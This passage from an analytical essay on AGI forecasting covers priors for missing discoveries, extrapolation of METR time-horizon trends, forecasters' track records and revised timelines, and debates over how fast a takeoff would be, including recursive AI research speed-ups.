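A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* objected that a constant chance per attempt is reasonable only over periods much shorter than the whole history of attempts. A researcher in 1957 clearly had less chance of building AGI than one in 2020. Davidson tested a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order, which made early success very unlikely. When both models gave the same chance of AGI within the first 100 years, their yearly estimates agreed to within a factor of about two after 50 years. This suggests that assuming a constant rate matters less than the inputs, at least once a search has gone on for decades.

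### A bad approach or a hard problem

The Pareto rule treats all failed effort alike. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) points out that an attempt can fail because the approach is bad or because the problem is hard, and the searcher often can't tell which. AGI is one of Wu's examples, because a researcher may not know which design to use or how large it must be to work.

In Wu's model, a searcher can spend resources at any time to think of a new approach. Some approaches never work. Valid ones take time to succeed, and they take longer if the problem is hard. Suppose half of all approaches are valid, and a valid one takes one year on average if the problem is easy and ten if it is hard. At first, the searcher thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard.

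After two years of failure on one approach, the chance that it is valid falls from 50% to 32%. If the searcher then spends two years on each of four other approaches and they fail too, the chance that the first one is valid rises to 42%. This is because the problem is now 91% likely to be hard, so two years may have been too short to test the first approach.

These failures lower the estimated success rate of every approach, but they lower it most for new ones. The first approach's rate falls from 7.4% to 5.1% a year, while an untried one's falls from 22% to 8.9%. The advantage of a new approach may then be too small to justify the effort of finding one. Wu proves that the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to old ones. If the searcher knew how hard the problem was, returning to an old approach would never be worthwhile.

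A forecaster should also ask how widely people have searched. In the model, with the same numbers, 20 years of failure on a single approach raise the chance that the problem is hard only from 50% to 53%, because the approach was probably wrong. If the searcher instead divides the 20 years equally among ten approaches and all of them fail, the chance rises to 99%. Most of the money has gone into LLMs, so their failure to reach AGI would be weak evidence that other methods would take a long time to find.

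### Nine years after the transformer

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used a simpler version of this reasoning against people who think AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer was nine years old, so Alexander expected the next advance of that size in about nine more years. With α at 1, the chance of finding it within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, and the chance of finding it within about five years is 25%.

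Alexander calls this Lindy's law, after a New York delicatessen where comedians used to discuss how long shows would run. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about signals from alien technology, derives a power law from the assumption that the average remaining lifetime is proportional to current age. If "nine more years" is the median wait, α is 1 and the average wait is infinite, because a few extremely long waits dominate it. If nine years is the average, α is 2 and the median is 3.7 years.

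Total effort may also be a better unit than calendar years. If the chance of success depends on total effort, setting α to 1 gives a 50% chance of success each time that total doubles. If it doubles every three years, the median wait is three years instead of nine, and there is a 90% chance of success within ten years instead of 81. The chance of success stays at 21% each year, because the growth in effort exactly offsets the way each failure lowers the estimated chance that further effort will succeed.

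These forecasts hold only if the growth in effort continues. If yearly effort stayed at its current level, total effort would take 4.3 years to double and another 8.7 to double again. But AI agents now do some of the research, which could make effort grow faster.

Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly. Later discoveries may be harder, but he thinks growth in a field usually makes up for this. However, the calculation should count only effort that could lead to the discovery. If Byrnes is right that the missing method will come from researchers working on small models outside the LLM paradigm, the number of those researchers matters more than the billions companies spend on larger LLMs. If those researchers' effort doubles only every ten years, the median wait is ten years.

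Alexander also argues that a new paradigm wouldn't have to start with small systems. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time building larger systems. A company that believed in a new method in 2030 could immediately train it with as much compute as the best LLMs use. If LLMs stopped improving, Alexander expects that laboratories would spend a few confused months trying out the proposals they already had, and that progress would then continue from where LLMs had stalled, at about the same speed.

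This is plausible if the new method can use the same chips and data, and if one of those proposals works. But it is hard to reconcile with the nine-year calculation, which assumes that people have been looking for a replacement since 2017. If laboratories start looking seriously only when LLMs stall, many of those years hardly count as years of failed search, and the search may take much longer than a few months.

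### If several discoveries are missing

At a known rate of 10% a year each, as in the example of Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas, needing three discoveries in sequence instead of one cuts the ten-year chance from 63% to 8%. The general formula for three discoveries, each with rate h, is

1 − e^(−ht) × (1 + ht + (ht)²/2)

The terms in brackets cover the cases in which people have found none, one or two of the discoveries by time t.

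If nobody knows the rate, the discoveries are no longer independent evidence. Finding one quickly suggests that the others may be easy too. Suppose all of them are equally hard and people have searched for nine years without finding the first. Under Laplace's assumption, the chance of finding k of them in the next t years is (t/(t + 9))^k:

| Discoveries needed | Chance within 9 years | Median wait |
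|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9 years |
| 2 | 25% | 22 years |
| 3 | 13% | 35 years |

If the rate of discovery were known and the median wait for one discovery were still nine years, the chance of making three discoveries within nine years would be only 3%. So someone who believes three major advances are missing should expect a long wait, but can't rule out a short one.

Davidson's results seem to suggest the opposite. Splitting AGI into 100 independent parts raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9%. But Davidson kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same, so making early success less likely made later success more likely. The model also used only the fact that AGI was unfinished, so all but one of the parts could have been complete by 2020. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks people have only a few of the ideas they need, can't assume that much progress.

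Even an accurate count of the finished parts might not help much if, as Cotton-Barratt warns, one part holds nearly all the difficulty.

### How much the assumptions matter

The choice of start date can change the forecast more than anything else. Most of these dates come from Alexander's list of landmarks, and the waits are for α at 1 from the end of 2026:

| The next advance is as large as | Median wait | 25% chance within |
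|---|---|---|
| The founding of AI (1956) | 70 years | 23 years |
| The multi-layer network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years |
| Models that reason at length (2024) | 2 years | 8 months |

Choosing a row means deciding how different AGI will be from today's systems. People disagree about this, and the rule provides no way to tell who is right. Alexander says the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AGI to keep deep learning but not LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects it to combine ideas from deep learning with something else.

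A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* saw no good reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's algorithm without finding it. Another reader replied that researchers have only recently been able to afford training runs with as much compute as a human lifetime, and that the price could fall from about $200,000 to $30,000 in five years. If a method needs that much compute to work, earlier failures are little evidence against it, and the search has barely begun. But the second reader thought this argument alone couldn't justify more than about a 25% chance within ten years. With α at 1, a search that has already failed for 30 years has the same 25% chance of succeeding in the next ten.

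The right value of α is also uncertain. For a search that has failed for nine years, it changes the forecast like this:

| α | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 years | 27 years | 891 years |
| 1 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| 2 | 1.4 years | 3.7 years | 19 years |

Davidson preferred values of α between 0.5 and 1. Cotton-Barratt suggested estimating α from problems already solved, but that sample leaves out unsolved problems, so it would make hard problems look easier than they are.

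Davidson's first-trial probability depends on which past projects seem comparable to AGI. Eleven large achievements in science and technology took a median of 75 years, but Davidson had picked them from successful fields. After allowing for that, Davidson settled on a 25% chance within 100 years of effort, which gives the first-trial probability of 1 in 300. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, according to the research group AI Impacts. AI has since settled several famous ones within months, so a historical rate can quickly go out of date when search methods change. Davidson thought first-trial probabilities from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50 were defensible, which give a 0.5% to 12% chance of AGI by 2036.

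All these formulas also assume that success is possible. The human brain is good evidence that general intelligence is possible, but a compact method that would make LLMs obsolete may not exist. If somebody gives such a method a 50% chance of existing and otherwise accepts Alexander's numbers, the chance of finding it within three years is 12.5% instead of 25%. If nine more years pass without success, the chance that it exists falls to a third.

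People who started out optimistic have to lower their estimates most. Davidson tried starting with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the failures up to 2020 raised that chance only to 23%. With a probability of 1 in 10, they raised it to 67%, because anyone that hopeful in 1956 should have been very surprised by 64 years of failure.

### Byrnes's 5 to 25 years

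In June 2025 Byrnes guessed that the next paradigm would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he defends the lower end by noting that GPT-4 came only five years after the first LLMs in 2018. In that time, developers also had to build huge data centres and train many new experts, which he doesn't think the next paradigm will require. He doubts it will take less than five years because researchers still seem far from the answer. He finds 25 years believable because simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, and he doesn't rule out a longer wait.

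This forecast is narrower than the Pareto rule allows. With α at 1, the chance that a discovery comes between 5 and 25 years from now is at most 38%, whatever the start date. Even a constant known rate gives at most 53%. To put much more than half the probability in that range, a forecaster has to believe that the yearly chance of discovery is low now and will rise.

Byrnes must therefore be relying on more than the length of the search. He also uses his own judgement of how far researchers have got in understanding the brain, which could be better evidence than any of these formulas but is much harder for other people to check.

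## Forecasting progress that accumulates

Forecasters who expect AGI to come from many improvements have more to go on than the length of a search. They choose a measure of ability, fit its growth, choose the level that would count as AGI, and divide the remaining distance by the speed. If the measure grows by repeated doubling, the formula is

time left = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present level)

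where the logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed.

### Measuring the length of tasks

Forecasters most often use METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes about half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates it. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. We can write such a curve as

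chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the AI's time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance falls. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the AI completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

The curve doesn't show how much success rates vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

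The estimated speed depends on the period. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. After METR (2026) added longer tasks in January, the doubling time was 6.5 months for the whole record but only 4.3 months since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements again in November, with much longer tasks. According to Faisal's (2026) account of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year.

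Suppose a forecaster decides that AGI means a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's earlier tasks could measure reliably, AI needs 3.4 more doublings. They take about 14 months at one doubling every four months and 24 months at one every seven. Starting from a 40-hour week, the forecasts for different targets are:

| Target | Doublings left | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
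|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.0 | 39 months | 77 months |

A career is 480 times as long as a month, but at the faster pace the difference adds less than three years to the forecast. Errors in measuring the present horizon matter even less. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would move a forecast by about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

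*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the same idea to a separate set of machine-learning problems. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 38 hours on these problems, about three times METR's figure for the same model, but the doubling time was similar, at 4.8 months.

### How trend forecasts have fared

On January 14, 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. By March, Cotra already thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The work-week horizon in METR's November results is close to the top of the range Cotra had given.

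These measurements are getting less precise as the models improve. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress at the current pace.

Most other forecasters also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. AI researchers had expected too little progress, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had expected even less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's own figures for what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026 were also too low.

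Cotra's best-known forecast used compute instead of task length. In a 2020 report, she estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "biological anchors" ranged from the computation in one human lifetime to the computation in all of evolution. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which were for neural networks that do about as much processing as a brain. She then projected when someone could afford the training, as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. Her median was around 2050.

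By 2026 most of the inputs had held up reasonably well, but the one for algorithmic progress had been far too low. In 2020 Cotra had only one study of it to work from. That study covered image recognition and implied that efficiency rose 1.68-fold a year. She rounded this down and assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Here is what different rates add up to over ten years:

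| Compute needed halves every | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years (the middle of Cotra's range) | 16-fold |
| 16 months (the study she had) | 180-fold |
| 8 months (Ho and colleagues' later estimate) | 33,000-fold |

Even if Cotra had rounded up, her forecast would still have been too late. The last figure is also problematic because much of the gain seems to depend on using more compute. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, mostly because she had thought and talked more about the question rather than because of new events, so even a detailed calculation like this one depends heavily on judgement.

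### Accumulation can also be slow

In 2012 Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their own fields had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10%, and few had noticed any acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Hanson assumed that the remaining progress would require only a great deal more of the same work.

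The method has done badly so far. If the experts were right and progress continued at the same speed, the 14 years since then should have added only another 3.5 to 7 percentage points. In that time, AI went from struggling to recognise objects in photographs to proving famous conjectures.

The percentages may have been misleading because people can measure the same distance in different ways. A 16-hour horizon is only 10% of a working month. But METR's shortest tasks take one second, and getting from one second to a working month takes 19.2 doublings. Getting to 16 hours takes 15.8 of those, or 82%. An expert thinking about everything a machine still can't do will give a figure like the 10%, even if exponential growth will soon cover the rest.

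If the remaining work consists of thousands of separate skills that each take years to teach, as Ng's account of data preparation suggests, counting the skills left could still be a better guide than counting doublings.

### Dates from current trends

The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built one of the most detailed models of this kind. The model first forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, defined as the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

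The group's early versions relied on the time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required horizon from three years to one in April 2026, after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. The shorter horizon takes 1.6 fewer doublings to reach, or about six months less at his estimated pace.

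In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave more weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simplest version of this forecast assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028. If uplift was instead 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considered plausible, the date moves to spring 2030.

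The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason to be more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their forecast dates sharply in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the increase. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening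 by November.

All of them now think an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Outsiders can't check the main reason for the change, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

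Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses a lower threshold, "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. He put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50% in an interview described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expected full AGI to follow three to six years later, covering the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

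Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI in April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

Different definitions don't explain this gap, although forecasters often blame them for such gaps. The AI Futures Project's threshold is at least as demanding as LEAP's, except on cost, yet the project thinks there may be an even chance of reaching it more than 20 years sooner. LEAP's members answered before METR's November reports, so some may have changed their minds since. The rest of the gap must come from different expectations about how far present trends will go.

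### Work that is hard to score

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the results. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, although it found similar exponential growth in the other fields it examined.

If every field improves at the same speed, a lower starting point delays mastery by a fixed amount of time. A field where the horizon is 1,000 times shorter is about ten doublings behind, which is three years if each doubling takes 3.6 months. If that field also improves more slowly, the gap keeps growing, and the headline trend is little help in predicting when AI will master it.

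Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this is happening. Naam compared benchmark horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the same models' benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. At the current pace, a constant 33-fold gap would add only about 18 months to a forecast. But from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied.

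The record covers only four months, and Naam estimated the benchmark horizons indirectly from Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Critics also said that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the AI's success rate however capable it was. Still, data on real work are closer to what forecasters want to know, and more such data could settle the question.

Results from direct tests of open-ended work agree with Naam's data. One task in METR's November update was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from Epoch AI's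 work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Newsroom America reports that computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. He said a fuller understanding will take much more work.

Models fall short partly because reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, and it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

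One slow ability can delay AGI even if all the others improve on schedule. Suppose AI can do 40-hour tasks when the answers are checkable, and this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Suppose its horizon for open-ended work is one hour and doubles every year. The first horizon would reach a working month in about seven months, but the second would take more than seven years. If AGI needs both, it can't arrive before the slower one gets there. And if open-ended work depends on an ability that LLMs can't acquire, its horizon may stop growing, as the single-discovery view predicts.

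### Whether the pace will last

A trend can also slow because people make the easy gains first. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

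By Clark's figures, the best models got through most of that easy stretch between 2023 and 2024. The horizon grew about as fast the following year, even though the tasks were getting harder, so the underlying pace of improvement had probably increased.

Reinforcement learning may also have produced some gains that can't be repeated. A company can quickly raise the share of training compute it uses for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%, but not much further after that. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no slowdown yet.

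Small changes in the doubling time add up. Six doublings take the horizon from a 40-hour week to 2,560 hours, about 15 months of full-time work. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, all six take 22 months at a constant pace, 46 months if each takes 30% longer than the last, and 17 months if each takes 10% less time than the last. In the last case, the horizon would pass every finite length within three years. No real trend can do that, but the spread between these cases shows why forecasters who agree about the past can give such different dates.

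AI's help with research is the main reason to expect shorter doubling times. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before. But he warns that a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later, though it hasn't prevented a roughly twofold speed-up so far.

### Mixing the two forecasts

A forecaster who isn't sure which view is right can give each a probability and combine their forecasts:

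chance of AGI within t years = w × A(t) + (1 − w) × D(t)

Here w is the probability that accumulation is enough, A is the forecast if it is, and D is the forecast if AGI needs a missing discovery.

Suppose w is 60%. For A, the forecaster gives a 50% chance of AGI within three years, but leaves some room for slow accumulation. For D, the forecaster uses the Pareto rule with α at 1 and nine years of failed search, and allows two more years to turn the discovery into AGI. The results are:

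| | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation is enough | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| A discovery is missing | 10% | 47% | 76% |
| Mixed forecast | 34% | 70% | 87% |

The mixed forecast gives meaningful probability to both early and late arrival. Most of its 13% chance that AGI takes more than 30 years comes from the possibility that a necessary discovery is still missing, although the forecaster considers that view less likely than the alternative.

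New evidence should change the weights only as far as the two views predict different things. To use Bayes' rule, the forecaster estimates how likely each result would be on each view, multiplies by the present weights, and rescales them to add up to 100%. For the coming year, the estimates might be:

| Result | Chance if accumulation is enough | Chance if a discovery is missing | New weight on accumulation | New three-year forecast |
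|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks keep getting longer | 95% | 90% | 61% | 35% |
| Open-ended work improves quickly | 80% | 40% | 75% | 40% |
| Open-ended work stalls | 20% | 60% | 33% | 23% |

Another year of LLMs completing longer programming tasks hardly changes the probability of each view, because someone who thinks LLMs lack an essential ability can still expect them to get better at programming. Progress on open-ended work is much more informative.

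The last column changes only the weights. After a stall, the forecaster should also lower the 50% in A, since slow accumulation would have become more likely too. But if the stall happened because companies paused development or couldn't get enough chips, the weights should stay at 60% and 40%, because a stall would then be expected under both views.

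## How suddenly capability would rise

Forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about the years just before and after. AGI might arrive in 2040 after a decade in which AI took over more of the world's work each year, or after a decade in which little changed. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to AI Impacts' summary of Nick Bostrom's terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

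Capability can rise fast without any sudden jumps. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares such a rise to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. In Davidson's model, which the essay discusses, AI goes from 20% of jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

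In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) separates two events that people often treat as one, though either could happen without the other. In a sudden emergence, AI systems matter little until one suddenly becomes extremely capable. In an explosive aftermath, AI improves enormously soon after AGI exists, however gradually AGI arrived. The wiki article *Sudden emergence* describes sudden emergence as a jump to AGI, not from it, and adds that people who say "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which event they mean.

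### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress it is worth. Suppose a technology improves by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If an invention now takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years ahead of the trend.

The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one equal to more than 100 years. Some of these trends were too noisy or short for a jump to mean much. In 12 of them, a jump of more than 100 years clearly broke with the earlier pattern, and ten events caused all of these breaks.

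*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten large jumps in technology. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried short messages across the ocean at a speed about 2,000 years ahead of the trend. But it sent words so slowly that a ship could deliver a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

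Some jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' first plane was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Planes then improved in speed and range, and the first to cross the Atlantic non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI could produce similar jumps in work that demands a minimum level of reliability, because years of small improvements would become useful all at once when AI reached that level.

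Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends sped up or slowed down fairly sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump should expect further fast progress to follow.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound. A commenter in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* took a more random sample of 50 technologies and still found big jumps in well over 5%. The size of a jump also depends on how the researcher extends the earlier trend. The SS *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if the growth rate was itself rising,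 as the data suggest.

Jumps were most common in features such as size, which are seldom the main purpose of a product. The 16 trends of this kind had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 had 0.7. None of the six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had a jump equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Even nuclear weapons, despite their power, weren't clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. Six trends are weak evidence, but they suggest that progress is smoother on what people are mainly trying to improve.

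Neither of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, jumped ahead by more than ten years of progress. But ten years is a high bar in a field that moves this fast. If AI's time horizon grows tenfold a year, a model that went overnight from a week's work to a 40-year career would be only 3.3 years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count as a substantial jump.

If general intelligence is one simple and valuable method, people might find it in a single step, causing a sudden jump in capability. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that such jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. To expect a jump from general intelligence, we would need evidence that it is unusually simple even among simple inventions, or that simple inventions cause more jumps than the study found.

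### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that advanced AI would arrive gradually, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would change the world almost as much. Weaker systems should therefore already be transforming the world by the time anyone builds the strongest ones.

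He also defined slow takeoff in economic terms, as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online. Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse system would come before a powerful one, but he thinks a system with 95% of the technology might have less than 10% of the impact. He gives three examples. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started working, there was a reactor that almost worked, but it had no practical use. A year before Bitcoin, nobody launched a currency that had all but one of its ideas and got a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in computer Go.

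Christiano grants that nuclear weapons are a major exception, but thinks the historical record mostly supports his view. The gap between people and chimpanzees is another disputed case. So far, weaker AI has clearly changed how its developers write code, but world output is far from doubling in four years.

Yudkowsky expects economic output to stay on trend until the end, partly because regulation and habit slow the use of new technology. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if approval takes months.

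The economic definition can also fail for a simpler reason. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily while remaining a small part of the economy. Suppose AI produces 1% of world output, and AI's output grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3%. In the year starting about 13 months later, world output would double, after growing by only about a quarter over the previous four years. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition, even though AI's growth rate stayed constant.

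### Thirty person-years or millions

Byrnes expects superintelligence to emerge suddenly. He estimates that getting from a new method's first impressive result to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. He reads *AI 2027* as implying that the same progress takes millions of person-years.

Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is about the longest Byrnes thinks this stage will last. It might also take only a single training run. A million person-years of work would take 5,000 researchers two centuries, so AI has to do nearly all the research in *AI 2027*. The world changes over months instead of years in both accounts, because Byrnes thinks little work will remain, while in *AI 2027* AI finishes an enormous amount of work quickly.

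Byrnes starts the count only when the new method does something impressive that LLMs can't. He thinks any obstacle still keeping the method from superintelligence would also have kept it from doing that. He challenges people who expect a gradual rise to name a bottleneck that would let a system do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research.

Greenblatt argues that capability could rise more slowly because early versions would be inefficient. He thinks they might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain. If efficiency doubled every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, closing that gap would take nearly seven years. Early gains might come much faster, and Byrnes expects the huge existing literature on the brain to supply most of the missing tricks as soon as people understand the basic design.

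Combining the new method with LLMs or human examples, as Greenblatt suggests, would also make the rise more gradual, because the method would start to help earlier and at a lower level of capability. He expects that more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use the same method on a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research. He thinks takeoff will probably last from six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

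Byrnes, who doubts that such mixing would help, offers Go as a partial analogy. Getting a program like AlphaZero to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting from there to far beyond any person took little more. Greenblatt, however, estimates that this second stage took 30 to 300 times as much compute. Go programs also spent years passing through the human range, often with help from human games.

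Byrnes replied that LLMs correspond to the older Go programs and the new method to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that, if so, LLMs would do a substantial share of human work before the new method overtook them. The new method could still be a sudden improvement, but it would arrive in a world that AI had already changed greatly. Byrnes describes a more extreme jump, in which superintelligence appears in a world much like today's.

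### Research that speeds itself up

Capability could rise explosively without a new method. Once AI can do AI research, better AI means more and better researchers, who produce better AI. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

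Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so doubling efficiency also doubles the workforce.

If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes the same time. If r is 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much research, so twice as many researchers take twice as long. If r is 2, each doubling requires only 1.41 times as much research, and twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

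If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, go like this:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 256 years | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 7 months | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |

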